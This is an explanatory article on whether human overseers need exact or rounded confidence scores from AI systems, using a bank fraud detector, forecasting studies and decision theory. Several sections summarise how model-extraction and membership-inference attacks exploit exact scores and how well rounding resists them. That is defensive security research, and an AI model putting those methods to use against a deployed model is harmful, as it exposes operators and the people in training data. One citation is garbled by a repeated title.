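# Do human overseers need fine-grained numerical confidence from AI systems?

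## Why confidence scores get rounded, and who reads them

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to their outputs. The score is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability that an output is correct, or that some event is present. A bank's fraud detector might label a card payment "fraud" with a score of 0.8734. Somebody at the bank then has to block the payment, let it through or ring the customer, and the bank has to choose how much of the score to show them. It can show all four decimals, 87%, "about 90%", the word "high", or only the label.

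Coarsening means replacing exact scores with fewer distinct values, and fineness is the number of distinct values that remain. Each remaining value stands for a bin, a range of scores that the reader sees as the same value. The table shows the bins that contain 0.8734, assuming the bank divides its three levels at one third and two thirds and labels scores of 0.5 or higher "fraud".

| What the analyst sees | Scores that look the same | Distinct values |
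|---|---|---|
| 0.8734 | 0.87335 to 0.87345 | 10,001 |
| 87% | 0.865 to 0.875 | 101 |
| "about 90%" | 0.85 to 0.95 | 11 |
| "high" | 0.67 to 1 | 3 |
| "fraud" | 0.5 to 1 | 2 |

Operators have their own reason to prefer the lower rows, because exact scores help outsiders copy the system and work out whose data it was trained on. It is an open question whether the analyst loses anything when digits are removed.

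### Where the number comes from

A classifier, a system that sorts inputs into fixed classes, produces a confidence score in the course of choosing a label. The model computes a raw number for each class, converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, and picks the class with the highest probability as the label.

Language models offer two further ways to get a confidence score. An operator can ask the model the same question twenty times and count how often the answers agree. Agreement in 17 of the 20 answers gives a score of 0.85, and only 21 scores are possible. The operator can also ask the model how sure it is. The model generates its reply like any other text, and the reply is usually a round number, so this kind of score tends to be coarse from the start.

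These numbers should not be called probabilities until somebody has compared them with what happened. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and observed frequency. If the detector gives 1,000 payments a score of about 0.87 and about 870 turn out to be fraud, it is well calibrated at that score. If only 700 do, it is overconfident, and rounding 0.8734 to 87% does not correct the error. Good calibration alone does not make a score useful. If 2% of payments are fraudulent, a detector that gives every payment a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it does not distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

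Overconfidence is common. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) examined the top probability that three image classifiers assigned to their test pictures. The median was above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and 0.994 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Rounded to whole percentages, the top probability would be 100% for more than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

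Calibration can also be checked to only a limited number of digits. Estimating the true frequency of fraud at a score of 0.8734 to within one percentage point either way, with the usual 95% margin, takes about 4,400 payments with that score. Telling 0.8734 from 0.8735 by the same method takes about 177 million. The last two digits can still help rank payments, but no bank will ever check them directly as a statement about how often fraud occurs.

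### What exact scores give away

The worry about copying goes back to Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They studied companies that host models online and charge for each query. One of the simplest models on offer, logistic regression, multiplies each feature of the input $x$ by a weight $w$, adds a constant $\beta$ and squeezes the sum into a probability $p$:

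$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}} \quad\text{so that}\quad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

The customer chooses $x$ and reads $p$ from the reply, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with $d$ features has $d + 1$ unknowns, so about $d + 1$ queries are enough to solve for all of them. Tramèr and colleagues copied their own model on Amazon's service with 650 queries, in 70 seconds and for about seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

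Rounding gives someone copying the model less precise equations. A score of 0.8734 sets the right-hand side, the log-odds, to 1.931. If the score is reported as "87%", the copier learns only that this value is between 1.86 and 1.95. If it is reported as "high", the copier learns only that the value exceeds 0.69, and if only the label is given, that it is above zero.

Rounding has to be fairly coarse before it weakens the attack, though. Tramèr and colleagues repeated their attack on models with several classes, rounding the probabilities to between two and five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used labels alone. Decision trees were a partial exception, because the attack uses the score to identify each end point of the tree, and rounding gives different end points the same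 score. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on all but two of the classification trees.

Withholding the score altogether did not stop the copying either. Tramèr and colleagues chose inputs near the boundary between classes, trained their own model on the labels that came back, and reached more than 99.9% agreement with the multi-class models. This took 26,000 queries on average, about a hundred times as many as the attack with scores. At Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, they would have cost $2.60.

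The privacy worry has a similar starting point. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) asked whether an outsider who holds a person's record can tell if a model was trained on it. If the model was trained on hospital data, the answer can itself expose a patient. The attack works because models often respond differently to records they were trained on. Shokri and colleagues built imitation models whose training records they knew, and used them to train another model to tell the two kinds of response apart. They then tested the attack on several forms of output, against a baseline of guessing, which would be right half the time.

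| What the model returns | Attack accuracy, purchase records | Attack accuracy, hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 92% | 83% |
| Three decimals | 92% | 83% |
| One decimal | 89% | 81% |
| Label only | 66% | 73% |

Rounding scores to one decimal leaves eleven possible values per class, yet it barely weakened the attack. Most of the protection came from going from one decimal to no score at all. These models were favourable targets because they had a hundred classes and were much less accurate on new records than on the ones they were trained on. When Shokri and colleagues attacked a two-class model of the purchase data, their precision was 50.5%, so this first attack would have worked poorly against a simple fraud-or-not detector.

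### Rounding as a defence today

Later work confirms that confidence scores help attackers copy a model, and that withholding the scores does not stop them. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers. Every paper that compared probabilities with labels found that probabilities produced better copies. Oliynyk et al.'s own attacks used only labels and at most 45,000 queries, yet often matched or beat earlier attacks that assumed a stronger attacker.

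For rounding to about a hundred values there is a useful hint from ordinary, authorised copying, in which a developer trains a small language model on the probabilities of a large one. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025)

 cut those probabilities into 128 equal steps, about as fine as whole percentages, and the small model performed only slightly worse. That was not a test of an attack, but it suggests that a copier could live with "87%".

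A different family of attacks aims to recover a network's exact internal weights. The original 2020 version makes tiny changes to the input and measures how the output changes, so it needs outputs with many decimal places. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja broke it by rounding outputs to steps of $2^{-31}$, around the ninth decimal place, without any effect a user could observe (*Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*). Newer attacks don't need the decimals. Chen, Tang and colleagues recovered the weights of small networks from labels alone, far faster than the previous method from 2025, though still with many millions of queries (*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, 2026).

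The method in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) protects privacy by filtering out unusual records during training instead of changing the model's output. It reduced measured leakage under a range of attacks, including one that used only labels, in some cases to almost nothing. Language models have proved hard to attack without scores. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025), two label-only attacks scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on scientific papers, mathematics problems and a discussion forum, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and did clearly better only on computer code. Attacks that used the model's probabilities scored as high as 0.83 on the mathematics problems. Hiding scores did protect some privacy in these tests, at least against those two attacks.

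Researchers in this area rarely count the loss to the person reading the score. Shokri and colleagues note that their countermeasures left the model's accuracy intact, but accuracy depends only on the label, which rounding does not change. Ullah and Khojasteh assume that legitimate users need only the top prediction, and their defence goes further than rounding by distorting the probabilities as far as it can without changing which class comes first. *Model-Guardian* (2025) presents another defence of this type and describes normal users as "unaffected" because they "rely only on top-1 classification or the order of probabilities". These assumptions leave out an analyst who wants to know whether 87 in a hundred cases scored 0.87 are frauds.

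"Round the scores" can mean two very different things. If 0.8734 is trimmed to 87%, the analyst loses almost nothing, and on the evidence above the change mostly hinders attackers who need many decimals. Replacing scores with "high", "medium" and "low" removes far more information, and neither Tramèr and colleagues nor Shokri and colleagues tested it. Its protective value presumably falls somewhere in the wide range between rounding to one decimal and giving only the bare label.

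### The overseer and the law

The analyst at the bank is an overseer, a person who must accept, check, override or escalate an AI system's output. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay alert to over-reliance (following the system when it is wrong), and disregard or reverse the output.

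The article does not require a confidence score or specify how many decimals or levels one should have. A provider could try to satisfy it with 0.8734 or with "high", but would have to show in either case that the overseer can correctly interpret what is on the screen.

The duty also does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, as updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. An amendment adopted in 2026 moved the dates back. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that it left the Annex III oversight obligations unchanged. The bank in the example would probably be exempt anyway, because the entry on credit scoring excludes systems that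 detect financial fraud. More detailed guidance may come from the technical standards that accompany the Act, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

### Read by a person, or consumed by a rule

The analyst may see a score of 0.8734 and weigh it together with the customer's history and other information on the screen. Only experiments with people can show whether the analyst would act differently on seeing "87%" or "high" instead, because that depends on attention and habit.

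The same score can also go into a rule or a calculation that no person reads. Suppose that the bank blocks every payment scored at 0.90 or above because that is its decision threshold, the probability above which blocking costs less on average than not blocking. A payment scored at 0.8734 goes through, but if the score is rounded to the nearest ten per cent, it becomes 0.9 and the rule blocks the payment. The bank also needs a number to estimate its expected loss. For a payment of 4,000 euros, this is 0.8734 times 4,000, or about 3,494 euros, which the bank couldn't calculate from "high". Exact scores also help with routing, the automatic use of a score to decide who or what handles a case. If 300 payments are "high" and the analysts have time for 50, the system can use exact scores to send them the top 50, but with only the level, the choice is left to chance.

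A bank that runs its own detector can feed exact scores to its rules, show its analysts only a level, and show outsiders neither. A bank that rents the detector from a vendor gets only what the vendor's interface returns. If the vendor rounds the scores to make the detector harder to copy, the bank's rules and analysts both have to work with the rounded values.

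## What rounding costs a decision-maker who uses the number perfectly

Rounding a score harms a decision-maker only if it changes a decision. A perfect analyst is the easiest case for working out how often that happens and what it costs. This analyst has calibrated scores from the detector, knows what each kind of mistake costs, and always takes the option with the lower average cost. The analyst also knows how to read a coarse display, so if a quarter of the payments marked "low" turn out to be fraud, the analyst treats "low" as 25%. No real person works like this, although a rule in software can come close.

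### The decision threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Blocking a legitimate payment costs the bank $F$, the cost of acting needlessly, and letting a fraud through costs it $M$, the cost of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking then has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and letting the payment through has an expected cost of $pM$. Blocking is cheaper when

$$(1-p)F < pM, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M} = t$$

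The decision threshold $t$ depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If they are equal, $t$ is 0.5. If a miss costs nine times as much as a needless block ($F = 1$, $M = 9$), $t$ is 0.1, and the analyst should block even a payment that is 85% likely to be legitimate.

The cost of choosing wrongly is the difference between the two expected costs:

$$|pM - (1-p)F| = |p - t|\,(F + M)$$

With $F = 1$ and $M = 9$, a wrong choice increases the expected loss by 0.1 when the probability is 0.11 and by 5 when it is 0.6. Mistakes close to the threshold do little harm because the two options are almost equally good there.

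A perfect analyst who sees a rounded score can go wrong only if the score's bin contains probabilities on both sides of the threshold $t$. The analyst has to treat all the payments in that bin alike, and so chooses wrongly for those on one side. In any other bin, rounding doesn't change the analyst's decisions, however wide the bin is.

### One threshold, several displays

Suppose that the scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, with $F = 1$ and $M = 9$ as before. With exact scores the analyst lets through everything below 0.1 and blocks the rest. The expected cost per payment, counted in needless blocks, is

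$$\int_0^{0.1} 9p\,dp + \int_{0.1}^{1} (1-p)\,dp = 0.045 + 0.405 = 0.45$$

If the display rounds to the nearest ten per cent, payments between 0.05 and 0.15 all appear as "10%". Their average is 0.1, so blocking them all costs the same as letting them all through. If the analyst blocks them, that is the wrong choice for those between 0.05 and 0.1, which adds 0.0125 to the cost.

Two levels split at 0.5 do much worse. Payments in the lower level have an average probability of 0.25, which is well above the threshold, so the analyst blocks them too. The cost is 0.50, the same as if the bank had no detector and blocked every payment.

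| What the analyst sees | Expected cost per payment | Increase over exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 0.45 | none |
| Whole percentages | 0.4501 | 0.03% |
| Nearest ten per cent | 0.4625 | 2.8% |
| Five equal levels | 0.50 | 11% |
| Three equal levels | 0.50 | 11% |
| Two levels, cut at 0.5 | 0.50 | 11% |
| Two levels, cut at 0.1 | 0.45 | none |

Five equal levels are as useless here as two cut at 0.5, because the lowest level runs from 0 to 0.2 and still includes values on both sides of the threshold. Two levels cut at the threshold work as well as the exact number. For a single decision with known losses, where the cuts are matters far more than how many there are.

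The loss also shrinks quickly as bins get narrower. With evenly spread scores, a bin of width $w$ adds a loss of at most $(F+M)w^2/8$, which it reaches only when the threshold is at the bin's midpoint. Making a bin a tenth as wide therefore cuts the maximum loss to a hundredth, so rounding to whole percentages adds very little loss.

These figures hold only if the analyst reads each level correctly. An analyst who trusts the detector's own label, and so lets through everything below 0.5, costs the bank 1.25 per payment, two and a half times the cost of blocking everything. That label suits a bank for which both mistakes cost the same, but for this bank they don't.

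With $k$ possible actions, the best choice changes at most $k - 1$ times as the probability rises from 0 to 1, so $k$ well-placed levels are enough. Suppose the analyst can also call the customer, which costs 0.3 and always settles whether to block the payment. The best policy is to let payments through below about 3%, block them above 70% and call in between. Three levels split at those thresholds work as well as the exact probability. Three equal levels would raise the cost by only about 2%, because the option to call keeps the expected cost of any decision from exceeding 0.3. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) similarly argues that full calibration may be unnecessary for users with a limited number of actions.

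How much detail a user needs also depends on their attitude to risk. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (Simeone, 2026) shows that a decision-maker who cares about average results generally needs the full probabilities. One who wants the best result that can be guaranteed with, say, 95% probability needs only a suitable list of outcomes that together are at least 95% likely. A payment has three possible lists (fraud, legitimate, or both), so three levels of fraud probability, divided at 5% and 95%, would be enough.

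### Rare and grave events

Rounding to the nearest 10% does the most damage when the threshold is close to zero. If a missed fraud costs 49 times as much as a needless block, the threshold $t$ is 0.02. A payment with a 0.1% probability of fraud should then go through and one with a 4% probability should be blocked, but both appear as "0%".

When events are rare, scores also tend to fall into the bottom bin. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 payments have a probability of 0.1% and the other 100 have a probability of 4%. With exact scores, the analyst blocks the 100, and the expected total cost is 581. After rounding to the nearest 10%, all the payments fall in the "0%" bin, where the average probability is about 0.14%, so the analyst lets them all through and the expected cost rises 17% to 681. Rounding to whole percentages would have kept the two groups apart. Four levels would also have been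 enough if the operator had spaced them unevenly, with cuts at 0.5%, 2% and 10%.

### The cost in accuracy

The Brier score is the usual measure of how accurate probabilities are. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. For a calibrated probability $p$, the expected squared gap is $p(1-p)$, which averages 1/6 when the stated probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

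If the display shows $q$ instead of $p$, the expected gap grows by $(q-p)^2$. When $q$ is the mean of a bin of width $w$, this extra term averages

$$\frac{w^2}{12}$$

| Equal bins | Added to the Brier score | Increase on 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000008 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.5% |
| 7 | 0.0017 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 12.5% |

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) set out the old result that the Brier score equals, up to a constant factor, the average loss from mistakes over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally. The score therefore describes a group of users who weigh mistakes very differently, or one user who has no idea what the threshold is.

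The Brier score can badly mislead a user who knows their decision threshold. For the bank with a threshold of 0.1, reporting only whether the probability is above or below 0.1 raises the Brier score by about 36% but adds nothing to the bank's costs. Rounding to the nearest ten per cent raises the Brier score by only about 0.5% but raises the bank's costs by 2.8%.

Two displays can have the same Brier score but suit different users. The supplement to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) compares two calibrated systems that classify medical images and have identical Brier scores. System A gives probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, with 0.5 in two thirds of cases, while System B gives only 0.21 and 0.79, equally often. Measured as the gain over never intervening, A is worth more to a clinician who intervenes above 25% (0.292 against 0.269), but B is worth more to one who intervenes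 above 50% (0.144 against 0.083).

Researchers often use plain accuracy instead, which corresponds to a single threshold of 0.5. Flores and colleagues had a language model review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three, and fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score. Flores and colleagues propose averaging losses over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20% for a biopsy. The same method would be a sensible way to judge a coarse display.

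### Where to put a limited number of levels

An operator who can show only $K$ levels has to choose where to place them. Varshney and Varshney (2008), in *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing*, solved a version of this problem in which the decision-maker combines a probability with their own observation. In their example, a referee judges a tackle using an imperfect view of it and the player's foul rate, but can remember only a few categories of player.

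Their method alternates between two steps. First, it fixes the value representing each bin and moves every boundary to the point where the two neighbouring values would lead to the same expected cost. Then it fixes the boundaries and finds the best value for each bin, which in their main example is the bin's average. Repeating these steps produces a set of levels that no small adjustment can improve.

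Varshney and Varshney prove that an extra level, if well placed, never makes the average result worse. In their example with evenly spread probabilities, the step from one level to two brought a very large improvement. When there are many levels, the loss is approximately

$$\frac{1}{12K^2}\left(\int_0^1 \big(B(p)\,f(p)\big)^{1/3}\,dp\right)^3$$

Here $f(p)$ describes how common each probability is, and $B(p)$ describes how fast the loss grows as the displayed value moves away from the true one. Doubling the number of levels cuts the loss to a quarter. If $f$ and $B$ both equal 1 everywhere, the formula reduces to the Brier result above, with $w = 1/K$.

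The levels should be closest together where cases are common and errors are serious. If both kinds of error are equally serious and probabilities are evenly spread, the levels should be closest together near 0.5. When one kind of error was four times as serious as the other, the best levels shifted, and their advantage over levels chosen without regard to seriousness grew.

In this setting, even a small rounding error sometimes changes the decision, whichever bin the probability falls in. This is because the referee's own view of the tackle can push the final judgement across the threshold from almost any starting probability. The two-level display, which lost the bank nothing, is enough only when the score alone determines the decision.

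### Decisions that need finer scores

One well-placed cut serves one user, but weather services have thousands. Meteorologists have studied these users' needs with the cost-loss model, which dates back to the early twentieth century. In this model, a user can pay $C$ for protection or risk losing $L$ if bad weather comes. Richardson explains in *Predictability and economic value* that the user should act when the probability of bad weather exceeds $C/L$. This is the same threshold as before, with $F = C$ and $M = L - C$.

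The ratios that Richardson collected from earlier studies differ widely: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting roads. One person can also have different ratios for different decisions. Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues (2021) found that participants at a live science event wanted a higher probability before going to the beach than before avoiding dangerous winds.

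A forecaster who turns a probability into a yes or no has to pick one threshold for every user. Richardson tested this on European forecasts of rain five days ahead, with thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%. Each threshold helped a different range of users, but no single threshold gave all of them as much value as the full probabilities. The meteorologist Allan Murphy had shown in 1966 that, for users with evenly spread cost-loss ratios, a forecast's value is equivalent to its Brier score measured against a forecast that always gives the long-run frequency.

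AI forecasts show the same pattern. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single yes-or-no forecast of unusual warmth one day ahead had value only for users with ratios between 0.06 and 0.56. Probabilities from many runs of a model had value for users with ratios from 0.01 to 0.71. The two forecasts came from different systems, so finer probabilities explain only part of the gap.

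Users with very low ratios need the most detail. A forecast based on ten runs can take only eleven values, and one based on fifty can take 51. In an idealised study, Richardson found that going from ten runs to fifty helped everyone, while further runs mainly helped users with low ratios. When the event was rare and most users had low ratios, there were potential gains from adding runs up to several hundred. Extra runs also reduce random error, so these gains don't come only from finer probabilities. More digits don't guarantee value for users with low ratios either. The AI models in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) were of limited help to users with ratios below 0.01 when forecasting rain and wind.

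One user's threshold can also change. On a busy day at the bank, every needless block takes time away from other cases. If $F$ rises from 1 to 3 while $M$ stays at 9, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The two-level display, with its cut still at 0.1, then has an expected cost of 1.26, which is 12% more than the 1.125 with the exact probability. Rounding to the nearest ten per cent adds nothing to the expected cost here, but only because 0.25 falls on the boundary between "20%" and "30%".

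When reviewers work from a queue, the cutoff depends on how many cases they can check. Suppose the analysts can check only 50 of the 300 payments marked "high", and the scores of those 300 are spread evenly between two thirds and 1. Choosing 50 at random catches about 42 frauds on average, while choosing the 50 with the highest scores catches between 48 and 49. Scores rounded to the nearest ten per cent do almost as well as exact ones, because 45 of the payments round to "100%" and the analysts have to pick only the other five at random.

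Rounding does more harm when a decision-maker combines the number with other evidence, especially if the number has been rounded to "0%". Suppose a payment comes from a device that turns up 20 times as often in frauds as in legitimate payments, and this evidence is independent of the detector's score. An initial probability of 0.1% rises to about 2%, and one of 4% rises to about 45%. A program that takes "0%" literally gets zero in both cases, because multiplying odds of zero by 20 gives zero.

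Finally, somebody has to set the threshold and check that it still works. If the bank records only whether each payment scored above 0.1, nobody can work out what a threshold of 0.15 would have done. The check should also use the cases that reach the decision. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani and Joshi (2026) studied ranking systems in which later steps filter and reorder the candidates that a model has scored. They found that scores could be calibrated when the model produced them but lose their calibration by the time of the decision. In a live test, their correction cut the calibration error at the decision point by 60% to 80%.

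### When the digits are wrong or unsupported

Poor calibration can easily cause a larger loss than rounding. In the bank example with a threshold of 0.1, if fraud is only half as common as the scores imply, an analyst who still blocks at a score of 0.1 blocks many payments that should go through. This adds 0.025 to the loss per payment, twice the loss from rounding correct scores to the nearest ten per cent.

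Hu and Wu's *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) turns this kind of loss into a general measure, the calibration decision loss. It is the most that any user could gain from having the scores corrected, over all decisions whose payoffs stay within a fixed range. If it is close to zero, everyone can safely take the scores at face value.

The measure is hard to apply to exact scores. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) explains that no finite sample is enough to estimate it if every possible correction counts, but that estimation becomes manageable if corrections must preserve the order of the scores. The paper also gives a guarantee for uniform-mass binning, a simple form of coarsening that sorts past cases into bins of equal size and replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin. With enough data, the binned scores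 do nearly as well as the best correction of a similar order-preserving kind, however much each kind of error matters to the user. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) looks for better measures that protect every decision-maker and that a small sample can still estimate.

The number of useful bins depends on how much data there is. The earlier figure of about 4,400 payments for checking a single score assumed a 95% margin of one percentage point. A standard error of one point is about half as strict, and at an accuracy of 87% it takes about 1,130 cases:

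$$n = \frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}130$$

If an operator splits the same records into more bins, rounding error shrinks, but each bin has fewer cases and its frequency becomes less certain. Sun, Song and Hero analysed this trade-off for uniform-mass binning in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023). With $B$ bins and $n$ cases, the error from noise grows roughly as $B/n$ and the error from rounding shrinks as $1/B^2$. The best number of bins therefore grows only as the cube root of $n$, so doubling the number of bins takes eight times as much data. If ten bins are right for 1,000 cases, a hundred bins would need about a million.

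### Can coarsening ever help?

Rounding cannot help a perfect user, who can already round the exact score or ignore the last two digits if they know those are noise. It can remove information the user needs, since the exact score can't be recovered from a label like "high". The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 that, in general, merging or blurring a signal's values never makes it more valuable, whatever the decision.

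Rounding can therefore help only when someone interprets or uses the score imperfectly. The operator may have too little data to know what each exact score means, in which case pooling similar scores gives more reliable numbers. Or the person reading the score may give too much weight to meaningless digits, take too long over them or misjudge what they imply. We can't determine from the mathematics how often people do this.

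The main experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* shows that people can react to a display in ways a perfect user would not. In it, 300 novices judged whether images showed a type of white blood cell linked to cancer, before and after practising with a classifier that was 94% accurate. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious, another saw well-calibrated ones, and a third saw only labels. When they later worked without the AI, only the group that had seen the overcautious probabilities had become better calibrated, so the coarsest display, labels alone, did not help. The experiment measured what people learned, not how well they oversaw the AI.

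## Geopolitical forecasts rounded after the fact

The calculations for a perfect decision-maker assumed calibrated probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. People who forecast wars and elections rarely produce such probabilities, and many foreign policy analysts doubt that exact numbers are justified for such forecasts. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this doubt in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They rounded a very large set of numerical forecasts with known outcomes, as if the forecasters had used only a few levels or phrases, and measured how much less accurate they became.

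### The tournament and the rounding

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA posed questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The volunteers answered online with probabilities, on average 76 days before a question closed. Friedman and colleagues kept only yes-or-no questions and people who made at least 25 forecasts in a year, which left 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions.

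The project randomly assigned some volunteers to teams and gave some, also at random, an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. At the end of each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters", and they generally stayed ahead of the others in later years.

Volunteers could choose how precise to make their forecasts. Of the forecasts, 49% were multiples of ten per cent, 25% were other multiples of five, and the rest were more precise. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an earlier analysis by the project's researchers, in which typical forecasters favoured multiples of ten while superforecasters were the most likely to use single percentage points.

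Friedman and colleagues compared four ways of coarsening these numbers. The first scheme has two bins, corresponding to phrases like "we judge", which imply only that a statement is probably true. The second has three bins, for low, moderate and high confidence. The other two have seven bins each, one with equal widths and one with the unequal widths that the US Director of National Intelligence assigned to seven official phrases in 2015. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin, so with three bins anything from 67% to 100% became 83.3%.

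They then calculated the percentage change in the Brier score for each question. Using questions rather than individual forecasts as the unit of analysis cut the sample from 888,328 to 380, but this was more cautious because forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

### What the rounding cost

The table gives the mean increase in the Brier score, with the median in brackets.

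| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Seven official phrases | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 (0.162) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| All forecasters | 0.153 (0.121) | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 (0.100) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
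| Superforecasters | 0.093 (0.032) | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Rounding to seven levels made most people's forecasts only slightly less accurate. Rounding to three or two levels made everyone's less accurate, and with equal bins the better groups always lost more accuracy.

The official phrases did better on average than seven equal bins because their outer bins are narrow. The lowest covers 0% to 5% and the highest covers 95% to 100%, while the outer equal bins are about 14 points wide. Narrow outer bins helped because 19% of all the forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. The official scheme moves a forecast of 0% to about 3%, and the equal bins move it to 7%. However, the official bins for "likely" and "unlikely" are wider than the equal bins, and Friedman and colleagues note that a majority of forecasts came out worse under the official scheme.

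The 562% is an average of the percentage changes on individual questions, and some questions started with scores near zero. If a group gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Two bins turn the 2% into 25% and the score into 0.0625, which is 156 times as high, although the absolute change is only about 0.06. A few questions like this can dominate the mean, so the medians are the better guide to a typical question. The 562% can't be the increase in the superforecasters' mean score of 0.093, because that would raise it to about 0.62. Two bins turn every forecast into 25% or 75%, so the worst possible score is 0.5625.

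The medians can also be compared with a rough theoretical prediction. In theory, rounding calibrated forecasts that are spread evenly adds $w^2/12$ to the Brier score, and dividing that amount by each group's median score gives the prediction.

| Equal bins | All forecasters, predicted | All forecasters, observed | Superforecasters, predicted | Superforecasters, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 5% | 10.2% |
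| 3 | 7.7% | 7.3% | 29% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 17% | 22.1% | 65% | 141.7% |

The prediction is quite accurate for forecasters overall, but superforecasters lost about twice as much as it implies, probably mostly because their forecasts were often near 0% or 100%. A calibrated forecaster with a Brier score of 0.032 typically gives probabilities near 3% or 97%, which are close to the outer edge of a bin. At the edge, rounding to the midpoint adds $w^2/4$, three times the average for the bin. A display with a few equally wide levels is therefore a poor fit for a source that is often nearly certain and usually right.

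### When rounding helps

Rounding can improve the accuracy of sources that are often nearly certain and too often wrong. Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts into seven equal bins and measured the loss of accuracy in each. Superforecasters lost accuracy in every bin. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts (below 14% or above 86%) raised the Brier score, where higher is worse, by 3.4% on average but lowered it by 0.5% at the median. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding them improved both the mean and the median.

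A little algebra explains this. Suppose a source states $p$, the display shows $q$, and the event really happens with frequency $r$. The expected change in the Brier score is

$$(q-p)^2 + 2(q-p)(p-r)$$

If the source is calibrated, $p = r$, so the second term is zero and rounding can only hurt. If the source is overconfident and rounding moves its number towards $r$, the second term is negative and can outweigh the first.

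National security officials appear to be well within that range. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officials, most of them military officers, at four colleges in North America and Europe. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time. The officials were considerably more overconfident than the tournament's volunteers. Their judgments were quick survey answers, and carefully prepared intelligence reports may be better calibrated, but the results are a reason not to apply the 2018 losses to everyone who works in the field.

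Here is what rounding would do to those 90% judgments, compared with a calibrated source that also says 90%.

| What the reader sees | Brier score, calibrated source | Brier score, officials |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.346 |
| Top of three levels (83.3%) | 0.094 | 0.308 |
| Top of two levels (75%) | 0.113 | 0.273 |
| The true frequency | 0.090 | 0.244 |

Rounding improves the officials' forecasts, although it makes the calibrated source's forecasts worse. Replacing the officials' 90% with the observed frequency of 58% helps them more than any rounding, and it can preserve the finer distinctions between their judgments. Friedman also found that two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance.

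### How many levels a forecaster can support

Friedman and colleagues also tried to measure how many levels a set of forecasts can support. They rounded the forecasts into two bins, then three, and so on, until a statistical test no longer detected a loss at the median. That number of bins was the threshold. It averaged 6.1 across 375 questions but varied widely, and was above seven for 42% of them. Neither region nor topic predicted the threshold well.

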